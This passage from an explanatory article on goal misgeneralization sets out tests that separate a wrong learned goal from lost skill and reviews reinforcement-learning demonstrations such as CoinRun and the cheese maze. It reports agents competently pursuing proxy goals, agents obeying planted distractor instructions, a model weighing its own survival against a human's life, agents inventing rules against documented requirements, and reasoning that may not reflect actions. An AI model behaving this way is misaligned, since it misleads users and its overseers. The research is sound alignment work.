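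Another reader suggested accepting only explanations in which people achieve their goals much better than chance. This would rule out the minimiser and the creature of habit. But someone replied that if human actions were unwittingly making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, an AI relying on this assumption might infer that people wanted that future.

Someone testing an AI system usually needs to infer much less than Armstrong does. He wants to recover human values well enough for a powerful system to act on them, whereas a researcher studying the coin agent mostly wants to know whether it is trying to reach the coin or the end of the level. A few assumptions may be enough for that, such as that the agent was competent in training, which its high scores there support. The agents-and-devices test, which compares goal-seeking explanations of behaviour with habitual ones,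 also relies on assumptions about what each kind of system would do.

Looking inside the system can provide further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player whose hand loses only if her opponent holds the two remaining tens. He bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call looks the same either way. If she were a program, its code might show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from his manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But this works only if a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the weights of a neural network are not labelled in this way.

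Even a complete and readable algorithm may not reveal an agent's goal. In another of Armstrong's examples, an agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switches to a different one. Each further press of X makes it switch again. The agent may like the first button and be forced away from it by X, or it may like the second and be unable to press it until X is pressed. X may also change which button it likes. If pressing X is treated as a distribution shift, the switch is a loss of capability under the first interpretation and a gain under the second.

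In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* judged that nobody could yet show conclusively that the published examples of goal misgeneralization involve a learned goal. It also suggested that this may not matter, since a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice. That is right for behaviour people have already seen, but whether the system has a learned goal still matters in situations nobody has tested. Suppose an agent goes through a door on its left, and somebody then locks that door. An agent that wants to get through may look for a key, while one that only has a habit of turning left will walk into the locked door.

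### Is recognising the goal a skill?

Another possible objection, from a comment on *2-D Robustness*, is that alignment may require capabilities, because a sufficiently dumb model can't represent what people want. If so, some apparent goal failures would be failures of perception or understanding, and the vertical axis would partly measure skill.

Sometimes an agent does fail from a lack of skill. Suppose the coin in a test level is the same colour as the wall behind it, and the agent runs past because it cannot see the coin. If it collects the coin once the wall is a different colour, the problem was its perception. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

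Failures caused by a missing concept are harder to classify. In Shah and colleagues' dialogue, Alice's assistant talks about Covid and vaccines, so it has noticed the pandemic. But it may never have formed a concept of where Alice would prefer to meet, since restaurants were always the answer. Shah and colleagues would count its restaurant bookings as goal misgeneralization if a little tuning were enough to make it arrange video calls, and as a capability failure if it had to learn about her preferences from scratch. Either way, the assistant uses its skill at persuasion to get Alice into a restaurant. The missing concept explains how it acquired the wrong goal, but doesn't make it any worse at pursuing that goal.

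The planner in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* has a reward model as well as a transition model. The reward model predicts how much reward a plan will bring, so a biased one makes prediction errors and in a sense lacks a skill. Yet the planner can still be very good at reaching the outcomes its reward model wrongly favours. The distinction between a wrong goal and a lack of skill therefore holds when the system's other skills still work and serve the mistaken goal. It fails when recognising the right answer is the whole task, as it is for the panda classifier, or when the system has so little skill left that its behaviour fits no particular goal. Many trained policies also have no separate reward model to inspect.

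A system can also understand an instruction and not follow it. If a language model correctly explains what its developers wanted in a situation and then skilfully does something else, a failure to recognise the goal probably doesn't explain its behaviour.

Sometimes the intended goal itself is unclear. In AXRP's *18* (2022), a podcast interview, Stuart Armstrong discussed how to extend a concept to new situations. A car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but after more extreme changes it can be unclear how to apply the concept. Alice wants to see her friends, but she and her assistant's developers may never have decided whether a conversation with a convincing simulation of a friend counts. If the assistant could offer her one, it would have no definite position on the vertical axis until they decided, however well anyone understood how it works.

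## What tests separate the two in practice?

Many combinations of goal and skill fit the same behaviour, so every practical test must assume something about which goals are plausible or what skill looks like. Researchers have the most freedom with game agents, because they can rebuild the agent's world and sometimes list every goal it might have. With language models, they rely more on instructions, separate measurements of skill, and judgements about written reasoning.

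### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test of whether a system is better described as a device, which responds to its inputs by a rule, or as an agent, which chooses actions that serve a goal. The test builds on a contrast drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws predict its parabola directly, whereas someone who said the stone wants to reach the ground would still have to explain the curve. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description would be a long list of weights.

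Langosco and colleagues used the test to define goal misgeneralization. Let a trajectory τ be the record of what a system does in one episode. Its probability under each kind of explanation is

p<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> p(τ | R) η(R)

p<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p(τ | d) η(d)

Here *R* is a possible goal, *d* is a possible device, and η is the weight each one has before anyone sees the behaviour. The first sum, the agent mixture, multiplies each goal's weight by the probability that an agent with that goal would produce τ. The second, the device mixture, does the same for devices. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, the agent mixture gives the policy's trajectories a higher probability than the device mixture does. If both kinds of explanation start with equal odds, the probability that the system is an agent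 is p<sub>agent</sub> / (p<sub>agent</sub> + p<sub>device</sub>). The same calculation ranks the individual goals.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20 × 20 grid. Each possible goal was either to reach a particular accessible square or to reach the intended goal wherever it was. Agents could have any error rate, while devices responded only to the kind of square in front of them. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

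| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the gap of 15.9 makes the agent explanation about eight million times as probable as the device explanation. The reward is low, so this is goal misgeneralization. In the third row, which is the capability failure, the device explanation leads by 3, making it about 20 times as probable as the agent explanation. The rounded entries give a probability of about 0.05 that the wanderer is an agent, and rounding can account for the difference from 0.0674.

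But the device explanation hardly explains the wanderer either. The device mixture scored about 69, the same as guessing each of the 50 moves at random from four directions (50 × ln 4). Orseau and colleagues had found the same with 100 random moves. Their device mixture scored 141.64 and their agent mixture 144.11, both slightly worse than the 138.6 for guessing, yet the test classified the system as a device with probability 0.92. It also classified a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, but there the device mixture scored 18.01 and the agent mixture 37.48. A verdict of "device" can therefore mean either reliable reflexes or noise, and we can distinguish them only by the size of the scores.

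The test can classify a system as an agent even if it isn't very skilled. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that was 36 steps away, and the test still classified it as an agent. The test sorts behaviour into two categories, so it doesn't measure the degree of competence needed for the horizontal axis of Mikulik's graph.

The verdict can also depend on which agents the mixture includes. Another system headed for a magenta balloon, then turned and went to a green one. With agents limited to a single goal, the agent mixture scored 92.14 and the device mixture 64.49. Lower scores mean a better fit, so the system looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues added agents that sometimes switch goals, the agent mixture's score fell to 30.30 and the system looked like an agent. They accept this dependence and describe the result as a subjective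 probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

The gridworld results are weaker evidence than they look in the table, because Langosco and colleagues scripted the trajectories instead of taking them from a trained network. For the wrong goal, the script took the shortest path to the old location. For the capability failure, it moved at random unless it crossed a known path. The results confirm that the calculation sorts clear cases correctly, but real policies may be much less clear. Langosco and colleagues add that useful weights for the possible goals are hard to choose, that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems made up of several agents don't fit the scheme well. To apply the calculation to the coin game, someone would have to list the agent's possible goals and work out how probable thousands of button presses are under each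 one.

### Scoring by the proxy

If researchers already suspect a particular proxy goal, they can write it as a second reward function and score the agent on both rewards, without using the mixtures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formally defines which levels distinguish the two goals. In its example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended return by more than *C*.

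A high return in levels where the intended and proxy goals agree shows that the mouse can find its way through mazes. If it then gets a high proxy return and a low intended return in levels where they differ, it is competently pursuing the proxy. If both returns are low in those levels, it may have lost its skill, or it may be pursuing a third goal that nobody wrote down.

One distinguishing level is not enough, because the definition requires only that some optimal corner-seeker would miss the cheese. If the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse may still pick it up by luck.

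The levels where the goals agree should also be as unfamiliar to the agent as the levels where they differ. Langosco and colleagues counted the coin agent's deaths and stuck episodes in levels with the coin in its usual place, and counted missed coins in levels where it had moved. The first count measures skill in familiar conditions, so it cannot show whether moving the coin also reduced the agent's skill. The agent still reached the end of the altered levels, which is better evidence that its skill was not reduced.

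Several proxies may also predict the same behaviour. The coin agent might have been heading right or for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separated these by making the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. This favours "move right", but it doesn't rule out proxies they didn't test.

The method also needs a reliable score for the intended goal in the situations that training left out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that researchers have one. Such a score is easy to get in a maze, but for Alice's assistant, the developers would have to know how much she values a video call compared with a dinner during a pandemic.

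### Retraining and brief tuning

In the retraining test from the comments on *2-D Robustness*, researchers infer a reward from a system's new behaviour, train a fresh system on it, and count the training steps needed to match that behaviour. If matching one agent in an unfamiliar maze takes two million steps and matching another in the same maze takes 50,000, the first agent has kept more skill. The commenter also considered training the fresh system to imitate the behaviour directly. This makes it less clear when the copy has become as competent as the original, though researchers might check by training a second network to tell them apart.

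The count depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and the starting weights, so it is useful only for comparing systems within one set-up. The inferred reward can also make a confused agent look like an expert. Researchers could first use the agents-and-devices test to discard behaviour that no plausible goal explains, but they would then face that test's problems too. The proposal did not include an experiment.

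Brief fine-tuning or a reworded prompt can show only whether the model already had the skill. Success is stronger evidence than failure, since a model that still fails might have succeeded with a different prompt. Fine-tuning on many examples may teach a new skill instead of bringing out an existing one. To check, researchers can fine-tune a model that never had the skill on the same examples and compare how fast the two models improve.

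### Measures of goal-directedness

Two recent measures quantify how strongly a system pursues a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness as how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, they construct the most random policy that achieves that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and competence. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the system best.

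In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = -0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = -0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, although they note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

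To apply this to an unfamiliar environment, a researcher could compute one score for the intended goal and another for the best-fitting goal in some large class. If both scores fell, the system would look less like it was pursuing any goal, which suggests a capability failure. If only the score for the intended goal fell, the system might be pursuing a different goal.

MacDermott and colleagues' experiments support the first inference but not the second. They used a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal square while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, both scores fell. They then kept the agent optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell because more policies now did well at it by accident. The best-fitting score stayed high because the agent went to the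 nearest goal squares, as if only those were its goal. The gap between the scores, taken alone, could therefore make a perfectly aligned agent look like one with the wrong goal.

Distribution shift causes another problem because the score covers only the situations a system actually visits. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment could separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to later work. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be intractable when the environment is large. For language models, the choice of variables matters most. Any deterministic system is fully goal-directed towards its own outputs, so we would learn very little from a score based on a model's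 text.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what its own skills would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual return - random return) / (return with full use of its skills - random return)

A model that uses all its skills scores 1, even if those skills are weak, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's skills.

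The tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contains random error. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and stacks them. The average height of these simulated towers is the return with full use of skills, and the average height of towers built from two random blocks is the random return. In an invented example where random towers average 15 cm, simulated towers 18 cm and the model's own towers 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be 2/3.

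Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then used its inaccurate figures anyway. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement someone else had chosen, but no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they stayed well below what its skills allowed. The models kept roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model as well as the task.

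The method assumes that a model understands how the small tasks fit together, since otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always did understand this, although in three of the four main tasks the researchers first had to hint that the initial guess might not be the best. The method also assumes that small tasks take less motivation than large ones. If a model were careless in the small tasks too, the estimate of its skills would be too low.

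Everitt and colleagues looked only at the goal in the prompt, but a model may stop measuring early because developers also fine-tuned it to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A low goal-directedness score shows that the model isn't fully using its skills for the task, but not why. The experiment also didn't compare familiar with unfamiliar conditions. To measure robustness, researchers would have to repeat both the small and the large tasks after a shift. Worse results on the small tasks would then indicate lost skill, and a lower goal-directedness score would indicate that the model was applying its remaining skill less fully to the given goal.

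*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by probing a model's internal states, and criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition in particular. The goal-switching example supports this objection, since adding one kind of agent to the mixture reversed the result. The objection matters less for comparisons, because a researcher who tests the same system before and after a shift under the same assumptions can still learn that something changed, even if another observer would have measured a different initial value.

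### Propensities and planted instructions

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates a language model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning tendencies such as taking risks. It extends item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. In a standard exam model, the chance of a right answer rises with the candidate's ability and falls with the question's difficulty. But too much of a propensity can hurt as much as too little, so each test item has a lower and an upper limit, and a language model does best when its propensity lies between them. For instance, a very timid model and a reckless one might both fail an investment task. The standard exam model is a special case of the new one, so a single framework covers both kinds of measurement.

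The paper covers risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). Researchers prompted models to show each propensity at levels from -3 to +3, then estimated the level from the models' answers. Models with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) adds scoring guides and test items for more propensities. The prompting experiments show that the scale detects tendencies imposed by prompts. To test alignment robustness, researchers would have to omit those prompts and check whether a model's own tendencies hold when its environment changes.

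*No More, No Less* (2026) tests agents that carry out work on a computer, using much the same logic as scoring by the proxy. It places two kinds of instruction where the agent will find them, cues that bear on the user's task and distractors that the user never asked for. An agent that does what the user wants should use the cues and ignore the distractors, while an agent that follows any instruction it sees will obey both. The dominant failure was obeying the distractors, and in many cases the agent still did the user's task. Capability and alignment scores were only weakly related. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability score but a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7's two scores were much closer together.

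When an agent fails at its task, *ConflictBench* (2026) uses a judge with a written guide to decide why. In a rescue scenario, the judge records a lack of capability if the model consistently puts the human first but the rescue fails, and a failure of values if the model weighs the human's life against its own survival or its task. This relies on the model's written reasoning reflecting what drives its actions. A model that writes well-intentioned reasoning but deliberately acts badly could be judged incompetent, although under the guide, a final action that directly causes the harm counts as a failure of values. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid judging motives by splitting errors into consistent bias and variation between runs.

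A model can also score low on alignment because it is too weak for the test. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed episodes from twelve models that had to work out a project's true requirements. In 72, the agent mishandled evidence about what the project needed, for example by inventing its own rule and defending it against the documented one. In another 24, its behaviour collapsed, typically into repeating the same call or rereading files until it ran out of room. Small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families accounted for 18 of the 100 episodes, and 14 of those ended in collapse, so these models' near-zero scores are almost no evidence about their goals. Checking the mouse's skill in mazes where the goals agree helps avoid the same confusion between a lack of skill and a wrong goal.

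### A formal definition from 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines goal misgeneralization without devices or probabilities of goals. It treats an agent as a map from every possible shift in its environment to a policy, and calls it robustly capable for a utility function *U* if its policy is optimal for *U* under every shift considered. An agent misgeneralizes if

1. it is robustly capable for the training objective *U* on the training distributions, and
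2. on the new distributions it is robustly capable for some other utility function *Ũ*, but very suboptimal for *U*.

In the paper's weather reporter example, an agent answers questions using readings from a weather station, and its developers check the answers against a different station. Then the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". An agent that is robustly capable with respect to *U*, which rewards accuracy, and knows about the jam will estimate the wind from the other readings. *Ũ* might instead reward repeating what the gauge shows, which would have had the same optimal answers as *U* while the gauge worked. After the jam, an agent that keeps reporting "no wind" would do perfectly by *Ũ* and poorly by *U*. An agent that answers a question about the wind with "Tuesday" would do poorly by both.

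The paper then proves that if two sufficiently different utility functions share their optimal policies throughout training, and the training method could produce any robustly capable agent, then it could produce one that misgeneralizes. The proof gives no estimate of how often this happens.

As a test, the definition has several gaps. It requires optimality under every shift, which no large trained system is likely to achieve, so a system that pursued the wrong goal competently but not optimally would fall outside the definition. The paper doesn't specify how low a return has to be to count as "very suboptimal". The phrase "some other utility function" is also too broad. If *Ũ* gives every outcome the same value, every policy is optimal for it, so the agent that answers "Tuesday" would qualify. Requiring *U* and *Ũ* to agree on the best policies in training, as the proof does, excludes that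 case. But the confused agent could still qualify under a function that matches *U* in training and rewards whatever the agent does afterwards.

This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and each test needs some protection against it. Orseau and colleagues restrict the list of goals and weight them in advance. MacDermott and colleagues can require that the system's goal not refer to its own actions. In proxy scoring, the researcher chooses the proxy before looking at the results. The formal definition states what such a test should detect, but someone still has to choose which utility functions count.

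| Test | Game agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Works in small worlds with a short list of goals | Impractical, because the possible goals are too many to list and weigh |
| Scoring by the proxy | Works well once someone has guessed the proxy | Works for narrow goals, such as obeying planted instructions |
| Retraining | Feasible in principle, but only a proposal | Too costly for large models |
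| Brief tuning or prompting | Tuning works; prompting needs an agent that takes instructions | Easy to run; success says more than failure |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Works in small worlds | Uninformative when applied to a model's own text |
| Actual return against sub-skills | Possible if the task splits into parts | Works for goals given in the prompt |
| Propensity scales | Designed for language models | Work for tendencies that have suitable test items |
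| Judging written reasoning | Most game agents write none | Works if the reasoning reflects what drives the model |
| 2026 formal definition | Researchers could check it exactly only in very small worlds | A standard for arguments, not a usable test |

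## Which failed first in reinforcement-learning agents?

When Mikulik published his graph in 2019, nobody had shown in an experiment that an agent could keep its skill but lose its goal. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented four demonstrations of this. A team of five built them at that year's AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and the work grew into the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues.

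All four demonstrations use games from Procgen, a benchmark in which a program generates every level, so an agent can practise on many levels and then face new ones. The agents usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The researchers then changed something that had stayed constant during training.

### The moved coin

In the coin game, CoinRun, the researchers tested the agent by moving the coin from the far right of the level to a random place the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, but sometimes it picked up the coin on the way, apparently by accident.

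Shah and colleagues checked whether these were accidents. They repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, trained agents from ten random starting points, and ran each for 1,000 episodes. They then made the coin invisible. The agents' average reward hardly changed, though it should have fallen if they had been steering towards the coin even some of the time.

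Small changes to the training levels made a large difference. jbkjr and Langosco trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some fraction of levels, then tested them all with randomly placed coins. They counted it as a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and as an objective failure when it reached the end without the coin. (For the 2022 paper, they measured capability failures in ordinary levels instead.) A commenter pointed out that placing coins randomly in 2 per cent of training levels cut objective failures to about a third. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level. Researchers have since looked for training methods that select helpful levels automatically, for example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

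The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more common as more of the training coins were moved. He guessed that a few randomly placed coins might be enough to make running right a poor strategy, but not enough for the agent to become good at anything harder. Another possible explanation is that an agent that turns aside for coins has to make harder jumps than one that runs straight to the end, so it may die more often even if it is just as good at jumping. If so, the two failure rates aren't independent, because an agent's goal affects how much skill it needs.

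### Two proxies in one network

The coin agent's network has an actor output, which chooses the next action, and a critic output, which estimates how much more reward the agent will collect. The critic's estimates help adjust the actor during training, but the agent does not use them to choose its actions, so the two outputs can generalise differently.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its value estimate was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned a proxy, but not the same one as the actor. In the test with the permeable end wall, the critic's estimate was typically highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor that had learned to seek high value estimates would have stopped there,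 or come back after passing through, but the agent always carried on to the right.

The critic's proxy was something like "be at the end wall", and the actor's was "move right", so predictions of the agent's behaviour based on the critic's estimates would have been wrong. Even a perfect critic would not guarantee a good actor, because the actor can learn its own proxy.

An earlier analysis of CoinRun, *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside a trained network and found that its critic seemed to attach value to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco tested that same network with moved coins. It ran past the coins, as their own agents did, and its critic generally no longer attached positive value to them. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier analysis, commented that the network might have detected the coin less strongly in its new position, or might have detected it but given it less weight. He expected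 a mixture of both. He also pointed out that the network had been trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun, so the test levels were less familiar to it than the team had realised. He still thought the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

### An agent that sometimes wanted the cheese

In the second demonstration, an agent was trained in a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the agent still went to the corner.

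Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that this description was too simple. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the path forked between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In some other mazes, it went to neither.

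Mini and colleagues could predict whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy from only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been 71.4 per cent accurate. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps to reach it. They found much the same pattern in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese confined to regions of different sizes.

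The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of numbers that correspond roughly to positions in the maze. When they replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the numbers came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often sent the agent to a place the researchers had chosen.

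So the network could find cheese outside the corner and go to it, and in many mazes it did. This makes it less likely that the agent missed the cheese in other mazes because it lacked the skill. It also means that a single position on Mikulik's vertical axis would be an average over mazes where the agent did what its designers wanted and mazes where it didn't. How badly its goal appeared to fail would depend on how often the test mazes put the cheese far from the fork.

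### Colour, shape and eyesight

In the third demonstration, the agent chooses between two objects, one that matches its training target in colour and one that matches it in shape. In the 2021 version, the target was a yellow gem, and the test offered a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always took the star. In the 2022 version, the target was a yellow line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent took the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. It seemed to have learned to look for colour rather than shape.

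The agent's choice of colour over shape is a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines. Nothing in the training reward favoured shape over colour, so the experiment shows how the agent resolved an ambiguity.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often could not see the objects it was choosing between. The software shrinks each image of the maze from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent that could not see the red line would go to the yellow gem whatever it had learned about colour, so its apparent preference for the gem might partly have come from failing to see the line.

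To remove this problem, they built a simpler 5 × 5 maze in which both objects were always visible. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem. Each agent took about 40 minutes of computing time to train instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes.

Many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are scatter plots that closely resemble Mikulik's graph. Each dot is one agent. The vertical axis shows the share of episodes in which the agent reached a particular object first, and the horizontal axis shows average episode length, a rough measure of lost skill. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach a target, and a random one took 96. An agent heading for one object would step on the other by chance in about 20 per cent of episodes, so the researchers counted 80 per cent as a full preference.

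They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. They then offered each agent a yellow gem and a line of another colour:

- **Red line:** most agents strongly preferred the gem and kept their skill. Several had no preference and also kept their skill.
- **Green line:** most agents kept their skill, but many now preferred the line.
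- **Blue line:** some agents lost skill.

The likely explanation is that an image reaches the agent as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to spot a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it uses the green one, a green line still looks like its target. The apparent preference for shape in the second test was therefore mostly a preference for a colour channel, which training had picked arbitrarily. This explanation is incomplete, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents' choices between green and red lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between a yellow gem and a red line. In their later maze experiments, Brown and Young avoided the overlap that yellow creates by using red, green and blue objects, which occupy one channel each.

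These results complicate any claim about which property fails first. The researchers gave the line a new colour each time, which looks to a person like the same kind of change. Whether it affected an agent's goal or its skill depended on the colour, and agents from the same training procedure reacted differently. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another agent performed worse than chance when both objects were lines in a single colour channel. A researcher who trained only one agent could have ended up with either of these and taken it as typical.

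### Goals that were useful in training

In the coin and cheese games, the proxy fitted the training reward perfectly. In the fourth demonstration, Keys and Chests, the proxy, collecting keys, was only a means to the reward. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth picking up. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

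The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this instead of opening the remaining chests. jbkjr and Langosco described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart when the agent gets stuck at the inventory. That behaviour also doesn't fit neatly into either kind of failure, because the agent is pursuing the wrong thing but has also mistaken a picture of a key for one it can pick up.

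Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a game with apples, shields and monsters. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five of each. It gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. If the agent has a shield, the monster and the shield destroy each other instead. Shields are therefore useful only while there are monsters left.

Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested on 200-step episodes. Later in the longer episodes, these agents had often destroyed every monster, but they kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The failure was partial, since they didn't ignore apples altogether even when no monsters remained. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, because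 they had met situations without monsters during training.

The short episodes contained enough information to reveal the intended goal, because the agent was rewarded for apples and never for shields. But pursuing shields first also scored well in those 25 steps, so training did not remove the wrong goal.

In this game, as in the tree-chopping one, the agent's skill creates the situation in which its goal fails. An agent that was bad at using shields would never eliminate the monsters, so shields would remain useful and its goal would look fine.

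### Failures outside purpose-built games

The agent that follows a partner between coloured spheres is a different sort of evidence, because another team had trained it to study how agents learn from one another rather than to produce a wrong goal. In training, the expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres. The agent also had a side task of predicting the partner's position, but it received no reward for staying close to the partner.

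Shah and colleagues measured the agent's score in 100 randomly generated worlds with each kind of partner, which stayed throughout the test. Nobody had designed the training to make the agent follow an anti-expert, so its failure is stronger evidence than the coin game that such failures can happen without anyone arranging them. The test was still artificial, since few partners would visit the spheres in the worst possible order.

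The language-model examples are weaker evidence about the order of failure. Gopher asked needless questions about sums with no unknowns, but it asked the right number of questions when there were one or three, so it had learned more than the fixed script of two questions in its worked examples. Its arithmetic, however, was unreliable. In one example, it asked for the value of *u*, received -4, and gave -4 as the value of 6 + *u*. There, the model seemed to pursue the intended goal of asking about the unknowns but lacked the skill to add correctly. The InstructGPT example can't settle the order either, because the feedback may have been at fault.

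### When skill failed first

The same games can also produce the opposite result, capability failure. In a talk about their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrated this with CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images the agent received instead of moving the coin. For the sphere-visiting agent, the equivalent change was turning its view upside down. Both changes impaired the agent's ability to make sense of its input but left the reward, the obstacles and the correct route the same.

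Changing the contrast alters nearly every number in the agent's input, while moving the coin alters only a few. A person might still see the contrast change as smaller, since the game is plainly the same. Which shift is larger therefore depends on whether we measure the change in the agent's input or in what a person sees.

The two changes also test different things. With the coin in its usual place, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end of the level should both run right, so researchers could lower the contrast until the agent was helpless without discovering that it had the wrong goal. Moving the coin has the opposite limitation, because it leaves the jumps and enemies unchanged and the agent's skill has little reason to fail. The choice of shift therefore largely determines which failure appears first. Even in the scripted gridworld test, moving the goal produced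 the wrong-goal example and moving the starting point produced the wandering one.

To compare how fast the two properties degrade, researchers would have to make both kinds of change together, for example by gradually moving the coin and lowering the contrast. Shah and colleagues gradually widened the range of coin positions, but they reported only the average reward. That shows how far the coin can move before an agent starts missing it, but not how well the agent's other skills would have worked with equally unfamiliar images.

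### The conditions for a wrong goal

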